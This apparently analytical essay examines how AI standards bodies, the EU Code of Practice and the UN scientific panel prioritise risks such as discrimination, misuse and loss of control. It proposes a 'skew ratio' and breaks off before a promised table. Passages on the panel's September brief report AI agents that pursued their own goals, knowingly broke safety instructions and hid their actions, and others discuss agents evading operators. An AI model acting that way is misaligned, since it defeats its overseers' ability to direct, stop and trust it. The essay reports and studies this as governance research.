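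JTC 21 fell so far behind that its parent bodies changed the procedure. A draft that did well in the enquiry vote could skip the second vote, and any comments would be held for the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reported that a small group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

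The ISO/IEC committee on AI is less representative than it looks with 45 participating countries and 25 observers, because most drafters need an employer who will pay for their time. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay some people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while experts from civil society struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Companies that operate in many countries can also place staff on several national committees, and so influence several votes.

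Public money reduces this imbalance only slightly. The EU's main fellowship scheme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, an average of under €8,000 each. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the range of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC.

Some of the people who know most about advanced models are also missing from the committees. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several similar companies were largely absent. A chatbot works without an international standard, whereas makers of network equipment have to agree on common protocols for their products to work together.

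### Measures, templates and willing experts

Fairness is a good example of how a committee deals with a contested subject. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to look for discrimination in hiring. If software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. That is below four-fifths, so it may indicate discrimination. A committee could easily standardise this arithmetic, but not the pass mark. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard based on the rule would be illegal in Britain.

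ISO and IEC avoided that problem in a 2021 technical report by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness. The committee wrote down the part of discrimination that engineers can measure. A standard may therefore cover near-term harms but leave out fairness, the question that most concerns the people harmed.

Loss of control is harder to standardise. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, noted that a Californian law, a bill in the US Senate and the EU's Code of Practice all address it. But when Apollo Research introduced the report, it said policymakers still lacked a shared, practical understanding of the term. Laboratories can test for some warning signs, but there is no accepted way to turn the results into a probability that people will lose control. Catastrophic misuse is in between, because researchers can measure how much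 a model helps its users, although NIST was still asking for advice on the method in November 2026.

Committees also prefer to adapt existing documents. ISO and IEC based their AI risk guidance on ISO's general standard for risk management, and NIST's framework draws heavily on ISO's risk standards, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*. JTC 21 built its draft risk standard on product-safety principles and borrowed its definition of a risk management file from a standard for medical devices. Product-safety principles assume that a product has a maker, an intended purpose and some foreseeable misuses. Drafters could add an AI agent that evades its operators to the list of hazards, but they would have to think of that risk themselves.

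An existing template can also make it easier to add a new risk to the standards. After its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, NIST said its future work should include updating its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. Extending those guidelines is quicker than writing new ones, but the people who do it may then look mainly for incidents that resemble hacking.

### Five texts compared

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. JTC 21 is writing standards for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk", such as software that ranks job applicants. The Code of Practice is for companies that develop general-purpose models, and its safety chapter covers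 only the most advanced models.

| Text | Discrimination | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Passing mention (fairness, in an annex) | Not named | Not named | In use since 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Named | Not named | Not named | In use since 2023 |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Named | Named in the profile | Passing mention (ability to switch a system off) | In use; framework under revision |
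| JTC 21 draft risk standard | Covered by fundamental rights | Passing mention (foreseeable misuse) | Not in the stated scope | Draft |
| EU Code of Practice | Passing mention | Named | Named | Final since July 2025; voluntary |

JTC 21 has finished one of its main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard seems to have gone through a second vote after all, since the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a ballot on formal approval that closed in June. The entry also marks it as not yet harmonised, so following it does not yet bring the legal presumption. The risk standard was still a draft for enquiry in May 2026. A companion standard on logging reached the same stage that month,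 with publication planned for May 2027.

Discrimination comes up in some form in all five texts, while only the Code makes loss of control a risk in its own right. The texts cover different things, so this difference is not clear evidence of a skew in the standards. Most organisations that use ISO/IEC 42001 run ordinary software, such as credit-scoring models, for which loss of control is not a realistic risk. JTC 21's scope is narrower still. The Commission asked it for standards on ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and all ten concern high-risk systems and their providers.

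NIST's profile is the fairest comparison with the Code, because both cover general-purpose models. NIST listed 12 risks, including harmful bias and help with chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. It included only risks that already had empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. That rule would have excluded loss of control whatever NIST's interests were. The Code's drafters finished a year later, when there was more evidence to cite.

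### Why the Code names loss of control

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control much as the UN panel later did. Companies must also look for further risks, and non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on. The Code lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies that might make a model dangerous.

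One possible explanation is that the law required it. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Article 56 tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that these codes were meant to help apply the Act's rules, including by classifying systemic risks. So the drafters needed a list of risks, whether or not anyone had agreed how to measure them.

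But the law does not explain which risks the drafters put on the list. Recital 110 of the Act, which describes systemic risk, mentions both harmful bias and discrimination and unintended problems of control. The drafters made only the control problems compulsory. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights group, objected that the third draft had moved discrimination to an optional list, and blamed a narrow reading of the Act.

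The drafters did have a principled reason, since the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A crude model can discriminate against job applicants, but only a very capable one can evade its operators. Civil society groups disagreed, arguing in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that risks to fundamental rights are linked to how developers train and adjust the most advanced models. They also thought a list that included loss of control but not these risks could mislead companies about their duties. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring companies to at least consider fundamental rights when they compile their own list.

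Others thought the Code too speculative. Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing platform, asked in *EU AI Act* for more attention to immediate concerns and less to predictions about technology years ahead. It feared that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers.

The drafting process made it easier to override both groups. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission (2025), but they commented on the drafts and did not have the national votes that decide a standard. If a few countries in a standards committee had taken up Hugging Face's objection, loss of control might well have ended up in an annex, and if they had taken up the civil society groups' objection, discrimination might have joined the compulsory list.

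The choice of experts probably mattered too. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, was already among the best-known scientists warning about loss of control. The experts had nine months, half the time taken by the fastest ISO standards that Roberts and Ziosi describe.

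The two European groups define "state of the art" differently. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft risk standard, it means what is now generally accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. In the Code it means the forefront of research, "beyond best practice". Much of the work on loss of control is experimental, so a company could leave it out under the draft standard's definition but would have to take account of it under the Code's.

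The Code also shows that drafters can name a risk without having a good test for it. They let companies decide how much of each risk is acceptable, as long as the companies set their criteria in advance. JTC 21's draft likewise requires providers to set objective criteria but doesn't fix acceptable levels. A standards committee could therefore list loss of control as a risk and leave the measuring to companies. The lack of a test explains why no committee has set a limit for loss of control, but it doesn't fully explain why committees leave the risk out altogether.

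Another possibility is that the AI Office wanted loss of control on the list because it justified a larger office. When the Code came out, its safety chairs asked the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and to set up a unit to monitor the frontier of AI development. But the chairs were outsiders, so their request doesn't show what the officials wanted. The chairs also wanted the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the Act's computing power threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. An office trying to expand its remit would have welcomed the extra models.

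The legal duty therefore seems to explain why the Code has a list of risks, and the invited experts and the lack of a vote help explain why loss of control is on it. One case can't show how much each contributed. There would be a better test if the chapter became a starting point for global standards, as the chairs hoped. If a committee turns the chapter into a standard and leaves out loss of control, the committee's procedure is the likely cause, because the law and the subject will not have changed.

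The legal duty may also have brought in companies that avoid standards committees. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta refused to sign. CSET thought signing would give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the Commission reserves this for harmonised standards.

### Leaving the frontier to others

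Roberts and Ziosi recommended that the traditional standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which are well established and suit general rules on process and management, rather than try to standardise the frontier of AI. Safety institutes and industry groups, which work faster, would write the detailed "leading-edge" tests, and the standards bodies would form partnerships with them. The standards bodies' relations with the safety institutes seemed weak at the time.

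This would be a sensible division of labour if the partnerships worked. Otherwise, standards bodies would have a respectable reason to put off work on loss of control until it was well understood, which could be too late. Roberts and Ziosi studied only standards on fairness in language models, and cautioned that their case was not meant to be representative. Their point about speed applies fairly easily to loss of control, but their point about clashing values applies less well, because governments disagree about what is fair, while hardly any want an AI system that nobody can switch off.

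The paper has drawn more follow-ups than replies. In *Safety frameworks and standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves with international risk standards, and looked for ways each could reinforce the other. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had already argued that the institutes were well placed to contribute because they have technical experts and are part of government.

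Roberts and Ziosi count the ITU among the three main traditional bodies. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeated their findings about slow procedures and unequal participation, then suggested adopting the ITU's own model of "pre-standardisation" focus groups as one practical way to close the gap. A joint group with ISO and IEC could write a classification of risks and a framework for testing, while the engineers' association IEEE could write further guidance on ethical design.

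### Turf among the standards bodies

The ITU's proposal looks like turf-seeking, because the agency treated criticism of bodies like itself as a reason to take on more work. A lack of tests or templates did not force it to do this. But it proposed to share the work with its competitors, and it already had experience with similar groups in health and disaster management.

The ITU also made its own standards look more central to AI than they are, by putting its method for rating the "intelligence" of 5G equipment in the same category as an ISO/IEC standard on assessing AI's impact. Yet its interest in networks also led it to raise an issue close to loss of control. It pointed out that no formal standard sets guardrails for "autonomous, self-modifying behaviour". It raised this together with the lack of standard protocols for AI agents to communicate with one another, which it had an obvious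 reason to notice because it has always written communication protocols.

ISO/IEC and IEEE overlap most on bias. In 2024 ISO and IEC issued a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, and IEEE issued a standard on processes for addressing it. Competition for turf could explain this overlap, but so could two groups of volunteers each wanting to help. Many of the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed felt overwhelmed by the number of AI standards and similar documents. One said that some standards writers treat every problem as a nail and ISO as the hammer. ISO also sells its standards, so it has a reason to publish on subjects that attract buyers.

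The rivalry between ISO/IEC and the European bodies has more to do with law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act's requirements for quality management and asked for a new standard. This gave CEN and CENELEC work that might have gone to ISO and IEC. But the two kinds of standard do have different purposes, because a company can manage its own risks from AI very well while its customers suffer. JTC 21 wrote its risk standard to protect people's health, safety and rights, and states that it is not for managing risks to the organisation itself.

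Turf-seeking by staff probably explains less in standards bodies than in other agencies, because volunteers, not staff, write the texts. A volunteer who works as a consultant may want a standard that clients need help with, and one who works as an auditor may want a standard that companies can be certified against. Both would favour a risk that a company can document. The lack of good tests also favours such risks, so we can't tell from the finished standards whether the volunteers' interests or the lack of tests mattered more.

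### A government edits the list

A government can order changes to a standards text after it is published. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). On 23 July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST reports the instruction in a notice above the framework.

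That July, a new government wanted different content, while NIST's expertise and the available tests had not changed. This is a clear case of a principal setting the agenda. The US government would find that much harder at ISO, where the United States has one vote.

The instruction clearly applies to a passage in which NIST asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce when they manage AI risks. The framework's summary also lists being fair, "with their harmful biases managed", as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST could keep that phrase and still comply, because the instruction doesn't mention discrimination by AI systems.

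NIST has not finished the revision. Officials protecting their turf might delay an order to cut their own document, but the original took 18 months, so the slow pace is weak evidence of that. The content of the new version will be better evidence. If NIST also cuts harmful bias from the document, it will have gone further than the published instruction required, either because it received a private order or because its officials guessed what the White House wanted.

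## New bodies: the UN scientific panel and loss of control

An organisation with no earlier work to defend should be freer to choose which AI risks to focus on than one with telecommunications engineers or a rights programme to protect. The British institute was also new, but it grew out of a taskforce of people who test models. The UN's scientific panel on AI is a better case for checking this idea, because its members assess other people's research and it runs no programmes or tests of its own.

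### How the UN set up the panel

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, as member states had promised in the Global Digital Compact. They asked for a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and allowed the panel to add thematic briefs on subjects of its choice. The panel must not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explained in its preliminary report that the military exclusion rules out chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. Member states therefore kept part of catastrophic misuse off the agenda, regardless of how dangerous the panel's members consider it.

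The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years, choosing them for their expertise in AI and related fields. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and their specialities include building AI systems, safety, policy and ethics. They have promised not to take instructions from any government. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

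The panel inherited no programme, but it borrows staff from organisations that have one. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates its secretariat from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Nine other UN officials acted as rapporteurs: three from UNESCO, two from the ITU, two from the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development agency and the peacekeeping department. Three people from the UN's university helped with editing and drafting and answered to the panel on matters of substance.

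The secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private body, for the money and in-kind help that made the panel's work possible. Neither the United States nor China was among the donors it thanked, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

### The July report

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, over one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. Evidence and findings take up 31 of the report's 58 pages. The table sorts those 31 pages by the main subject of each section, with counts rounded to the nearest half page.

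| Main subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Harm to information, rights, children and culture | 8.5 |
| State of the technology and how to measure it | 6.5 |
| Unequal access to AI, and its concentration in a few firms and countries | 4.5 |
| Benefits in health, education, science and farming | 3.5 |
| Security, including misuse, and the environment | 2.5 |
| Governance | 2.5 |
| AI agents, including loss of control | 1.5 |
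| Economy and jobs | 1.5 |

The panel gives the most space to near-term harms, even without counting jobs. Loss of control has no section of its own. The panel discusses it mainly under AI agents and briefly under deception, security and governance, for about a page in total. Misuse gets more space, largely because of a long box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel listed biological misuse by private groups among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

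Page counts are a crude measure, since a chart can take up as much room as an argument. The panel was also blunter in its executive summary, writing that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". The people presenting the report on 1 July stressed different parts of it. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). In a United Nations press release, Gill talked about displaced workers, inequality and communities that depend on systems "built without them in mind". According to CADE's summary, Ressa was concerned that the present direction of development could keep humanity from enjoying AI's full benefits.

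The balance of the July report is close to what the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office would probably have chosen, and those three supplied seven of the nine rapporteurs. Inherited competence could explain this, but so could the panel's instructions and membership. States had asked for a survey of opportunities as well as risks, and a panel that includes specialists in children's rights, African languages and medical AI would be likely to write about those subjects without prompting. Nobody has published an account of what the rapporteurs drafted, so their influence is unknown.

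### The September brief

In July the panel named some subjects for future briefs: the environment, child safety, whether governance instruments work, and uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance. It described the list as open. The list did not include loss of control, but on 21 September the panel made that the subject of its first brief.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited that summer's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as the reason for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. On the page introducing the brief, the panel called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to loss of control. Responding to the incident fits the panel's earlier promise to issue briefs on pressing issues as they arose. The incident was also unusually well documented, because both companies had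 disclosed details and METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated.

The panel defines loss of control only by whether people can reliably direct or stop a system, and its definition does not mention catastrophe. Loss of control in this sense can be local and brief, so the panel can treat a contained incident as evidence about a much larger danger. For the same reason, a reader who sees the term in a headline may imagine something far worse than the panel has claimed.

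The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It did not treat the lack of a prediction as reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It made no recommendations but reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, as options for governments to consider.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two interpretations of the incident in its press release. The "default interpretation" was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. Most of the criticism concerns how much weight the panel gave to the second interpretation.

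Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say agents will take harmful shortcuts if a developer gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. In their view, the panel treated a company's carelessness as a technical problem and played down legal liability, which would give governments a reason to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also object to wording that seems to attribute motives to agents, such as a passage about agents "willingly" risking their own reward for the sake of the group. The panel had said that words like "goal" and "try" were shorthand for behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think it later forgot this.

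The complaint about language is fair. The larger objection is weaker, because by misalignment the panel means agents that take harmful shortcuts towards a fixed goal. The two sides disagree more about how widespread the fault is. If the problem were one company's poor safeguards, liability would give it and its competitors a strong reason to improve. But a court would struggle to define reasonable care if the fault lies in training methods that every leading company uses, which is one of the difficulties with liability that the panel raised.

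The dispute also shows that a body without a programme still has a field of expertise. This panel's expertise is in science, so when it studies an accident it will tend to find a scientific problem. A panel of lawyers might have written the brief that Tucker and colleagues wanted.

### Why loss of control came first

The panel had the same members, co-chairs, secretariat, donors and mandate in September as in July, so none of these can explain on its own why a risk that had filled about a page became the subject of a whole brief. The incident can explain the change, because the panel did not mention it in July and it was the obvious new fact in September.

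But someone judged that a breach of computer systems, which people stopped, mattered more or was more urgent than other harms the panel had already reported. In July, the panel had reported that families blamed chatbots for suicides, and that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Child safety was on its list of planned briefs, so it could have started there and pointed to more victims.

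Bengio is the most likely source of that judgement. On 20 February 2026, before the panel had met, he was already describing autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The press release for the brief quotes him and Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI safety, but not Ressa. But he is one of 40 members, and the panel publishes by broad consensus. If he could impose his priorities, loss of control would probably have had its own section in July. The incident seems more likely to have given him and like-minded members an argument that the others accepted.

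The panel has no operating programme, which explains why nothing stopped it from taking up loss of control. The UN agencies had put off the question of existential risk in 2024, and none has a programme on loss of control that the panel would have had to work around. Another advisory body has also taken up the subject. In a brief on AI deception published by UNU, the UN's university, a scientific advisory board warned that deception could lead to loss of control. The two cases are not fully independent, because the board's reading list includes two works by Bengio. Having no operating programme also leaves a body free to choose any neglected subject, so it cannot explain why the panel chose this one.

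The panel may also have wanted to prove its worth. It is new and relies on borrowed staff and voluntary funding, so it has more reason than most bodies to seek attention. It released an unedited version of the brief as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, and offered members for interviews. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term that fits the UN's role. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is true and also supports the case for international bodies like the panel.

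There were signs of this in July as well, when the panel called itself the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. It described the safety summits, standards bodies and network of safety institutes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and named a UN platform as a promising place for a more sustained dialogue. The panel may not prescribe policy, but this comes close to bidding for that role on the UN's behalf. Still, a wish for attention doesn't explain well why the panel chose loss of control as its subject, since a brief on child safety would also have made the news that week and would have annoyed fewer people.

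The incident best explains the timing, and the views of Bengio and some other members best explain why the panel responded to this incident and not another. Minutes of the panel's meetings would show how the members decided. Without them, the panel's next few briefs will help. The incident was probably decisive if the panel goes back to the July list, but the members' own priorities probably were if it keeps returning to loss of control without a new incident.

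### A narrower report with the same chair

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which has a different mandate from the UN panel. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he recounts that he took on the job in November 2023, after 30 countries, the EU and the UN had agreed at the British safety summit at Bletchley Park to commission the study. The 75 experts who contributed to the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had full discretion over its content, as the UN panel's members did. But their subject was general-purpose AI and the management of its risks, whereas the UN panel also had to cover benefits and development.

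In July the difference in mandates seems to have mattered more than the shared chair, since the UN panel gave most of its space to other topics. But the panel took some of its main ideas from the narrower report. It cited the 2026 edition when defining alignment problems and again for the "evidence dilemma", the argument that governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. The panel made this dilemma its central message to policymakers. The panel's members had only three months, so it is not surprising that they borrowed from a finished assessment that one of them had led.

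*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommended that the UN produce a broad assessment with close involvement from member states, and that independent scientists write a separate, narrower report on the risks of advanced AI under a different host. It argued that a single report can hardly be both a negotiated document that every government accepts and a quick, frank account of a contested danger. Under this plan, loss of control would be covered mainly in the scientists' report.

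The UN panel fits neither half of the plan. It has the UN's name and broad subject, but its scientists write without government approval, and in September they chose the same subject as the narrower report, which duplicates some work. But the panel can reach governments that had no part in the Bletchley process, many of which have no experts of their own to assess advanced models.

### Whether UN officials designed their own successor

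In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson found that the staff of existing international organisations often help to design new ones, and use this role to shield the new bodies from control by states. If so, a new body carries forward the interests of the officials who planned it, even without a programme of its own.

Much of this fits the panel. Gill's former office ran the secretariat of the advisory body that proposed the panel, and his present office coordinates the panel's own secretariat. The design also limits government control. Members choose the subjects of their briefs and publish them without anyone's approval, whereas governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries line by line.

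States kept some control, however. They appoint the members, who serve for only three years, and they wrote the ban on military subjects into the resolution. They may also have wanted an independent panel themselves, because governments that distrust one another have little use for a report that their rivals could edit. The rules that protect the panel from governments also protect it from UN officials. Johnson's account would fit better if there were evidence that officials had drafted these protections and states had given way.

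Gill's office has an institutional interest in the panel becoming important, whichever risk the panel writes about. He spoke about inequality at the July launch, but the first brief was about something else, so he does not seem to have dictated the subject. His office can leave that choice to the scientists and still benefit from the attention.

### Responses from states and agencies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes mainly for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting that the General Assembly set up alongside it. Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the preliminary report as its scientific starting point, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The brief came out eleven weeks later. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, so governments have not yet been able to discuss the brief at a Dialogue.

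Speakers at the Security Council did discuss the brief's subject on 23 September, two days after the brief came out. France had called the meeting, and Bengio spoke as the panel's co-chair. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named three threats (catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control) and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also talked about keeping AI under human control.

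Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes mostly familiar positions from the governments. France wanted common rules within the UN. China asked for equal weight on development and security. Britain's foreign secretary called for safety, transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative agreed that reducing the risks begins with human control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI altogether.

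A Security Council meeting on loss of control is weaker evidence that the panel influences the agenda than it looks. A meeting of ministers and company heads takes longer than two days to arrange, and AI came up throughout the General Assembly's opening week, as the title of the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) suggests. The governments in Xinhua's account stated their policies on AI and did not respond to the panel's findings. The panel and the Council may well both have been reacting to the summer's incident.

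Bengio went further in the Security Council than the panel had in the brief. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for the licensing of frontier AI. He also told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The panel may not prescribe policy and had made no recommendations. Bengio is entitled to his own opinion, but governments that dislike licensing now have an excuse to treat the brief as one scientist's campaign.

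UN agencies reacted much less visibly. The Economic Commission for Africa republished the press release (UNECA, *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together*, 2026), which spreads the findings without committing the commission to any action or position. Agencies with staff in the panel's secretariat, such as the ITU and UNESCO, would find it awkward to object in public.

On 1 July, the day the panel released its preliminary report, the ITU and a group of political and business leaders announced an AI for Good Global Commission to address AI's development and risks. Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce will chair it, and the ITU's head will be its permanent vice-chair. This could be an established agency's response to a new body, but the ITU's annual AI for Good summit was only days away and would explain the date equally well. The AI priorities published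 after the ITU's November conference, two months after the brief, do not include loss of control.

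## Measuring whether attention to AI risks is skewed

The ITU and the UN panel give loss of control very different amounts of attention, but such differences may cancel out across institutions. To find out whether they do, a researcher needs a measure of attention and a standard to compare it with.

### The skew ratio

A simple measure is

skew ratio = share of attention a risk gets ÷ share of attention a baseline assigns it

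Skew can be measured as the ratio of the attention a risk gets to the attention a baseline assigns it. A ratio of 2 means the risk gets twice the attention the baseline assigns, and 0.5 means half. Attention can be staff time, money, pages or meetings, and the baseline can be any stated rule for how much each risk deserves. The ratio has to stay away from 1 for some time, not just one unusual quarter, to show a lasting gap.

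Suppose a country's officials divide their working hours on AI so that 40% go to near-term harms, 40% to catastrophic misuse and 20% to loss of control. To judge whether this split is skewed, one analyst uses experts' severity ratings as the baseline and another uses recorded incidents.

| Risk | Share of attention | Share by expert severity | Ratio | Share by recorded incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
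| Near-term harms | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Catastrophic misuse | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 16% | 2.5 |
| Loss of control | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 4% | 5.0 |

Both analysts looked at the same agenda and did the arithmetic correctly, but the first would tell the minister to move staff from near-term harms to loss of control, and the second would recommend the reverse.

### Why the baseline carries the dispute

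Recorded incidents cover only harm that AI has already done, so using them as the baseline gives almost no weight to a disaster that has never happened. Severity ratings weight such a disaster by how likely and how bad experts think it would be. Someone who believes governments owe most to people suffering now will prefer incidents, while someone who believes a small chance of a million deaths outweighs a great many frauds will prefer severity ratings. Counting documents can't settle that disagreement, and an analyst who picks a baseline without defending it has assumed one of these views.

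Incident records can also reflect what journalists choose to cover. The OECD's monitor, which collects its entries from the media, listed about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest. Journalists also cover some risks more than others. In North American coverage of AI, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found societal risks in 50.9% of the sample and existential risks in 6.7%. Measuring officials' attention against a baseline built on media reports therefore partly compares it with journalists' attention.

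Expert ratings are no more straightforward, since a single survey can provide at least three baselines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, which would justify giving them almost equal attention. But the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information, which would justify giving the first 1.7 times as much attention as the second. When the experts picked their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

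The survey's definition of catastrophe also contains a value judgement. It covers more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which equates one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that the two thresholds might not be equivalent. A higher dollar threshold would have made fraud and unemployment look less catastrophic.

Even a perfect severity rating would not show where attention does the most good. The experts thought that practical, affordable measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by about 8 percentage points, to 9%. For inequality and unemployment, they put the chance at 11% even with such measures. A government might reasonably put more effort into the risks it can reduce most, in which case the best ratio would not be 1.

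### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count for a single government. It covers 684 US federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They include both proposed and enacted laws, and their last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks and 14 sectors. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 meant a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 meant clearly described measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

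Security flaws in AI systems appeared most often, in 332 documents. Inadequate governance, unreliable performance and competitive races each appeared in more than 250. The use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm appeared in 112, discrimination in 87, and AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, in 38. Nine documents mentioned risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and none mentioned the welfare of AI systems. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents mentioning it described detailed measures.

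National security appeared in 415 documents, more than any other sector, followed by public administration and scientific services with 392 each. Finance appeared in only 93, and accommodation and food services came last with 33.

Hung and colleagues compared this coverage with the same 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. They converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which converts to 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. To get one figure per sector, they squared the sector's 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root. Finance had the largest gap when they counted only how often documents mentioned a sector. When they also counted the level of detail, finance and health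 care had the largest gaps.

Squaring removes the sign, so too much attention raises a sector's score just as too little does. An extremely vulnerable sector could reach a gap of zero only if every document on every risk mentioned it. Because of these limitations, Hung and colleagues treat the scores as a rough ranking. They also point out that finance and health care already have heavy general regulation, which AGORA mostly excludes.

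The vulnerability ratings concern sectors, so they do not show whether any risk gets too much or too little attention overall. For a rough check, the table combines the experts' estimates of catastrophe with the document counts for the five risks the experts rated most severe, plus misalignment. The ratios compare each risk's share within this group of six.

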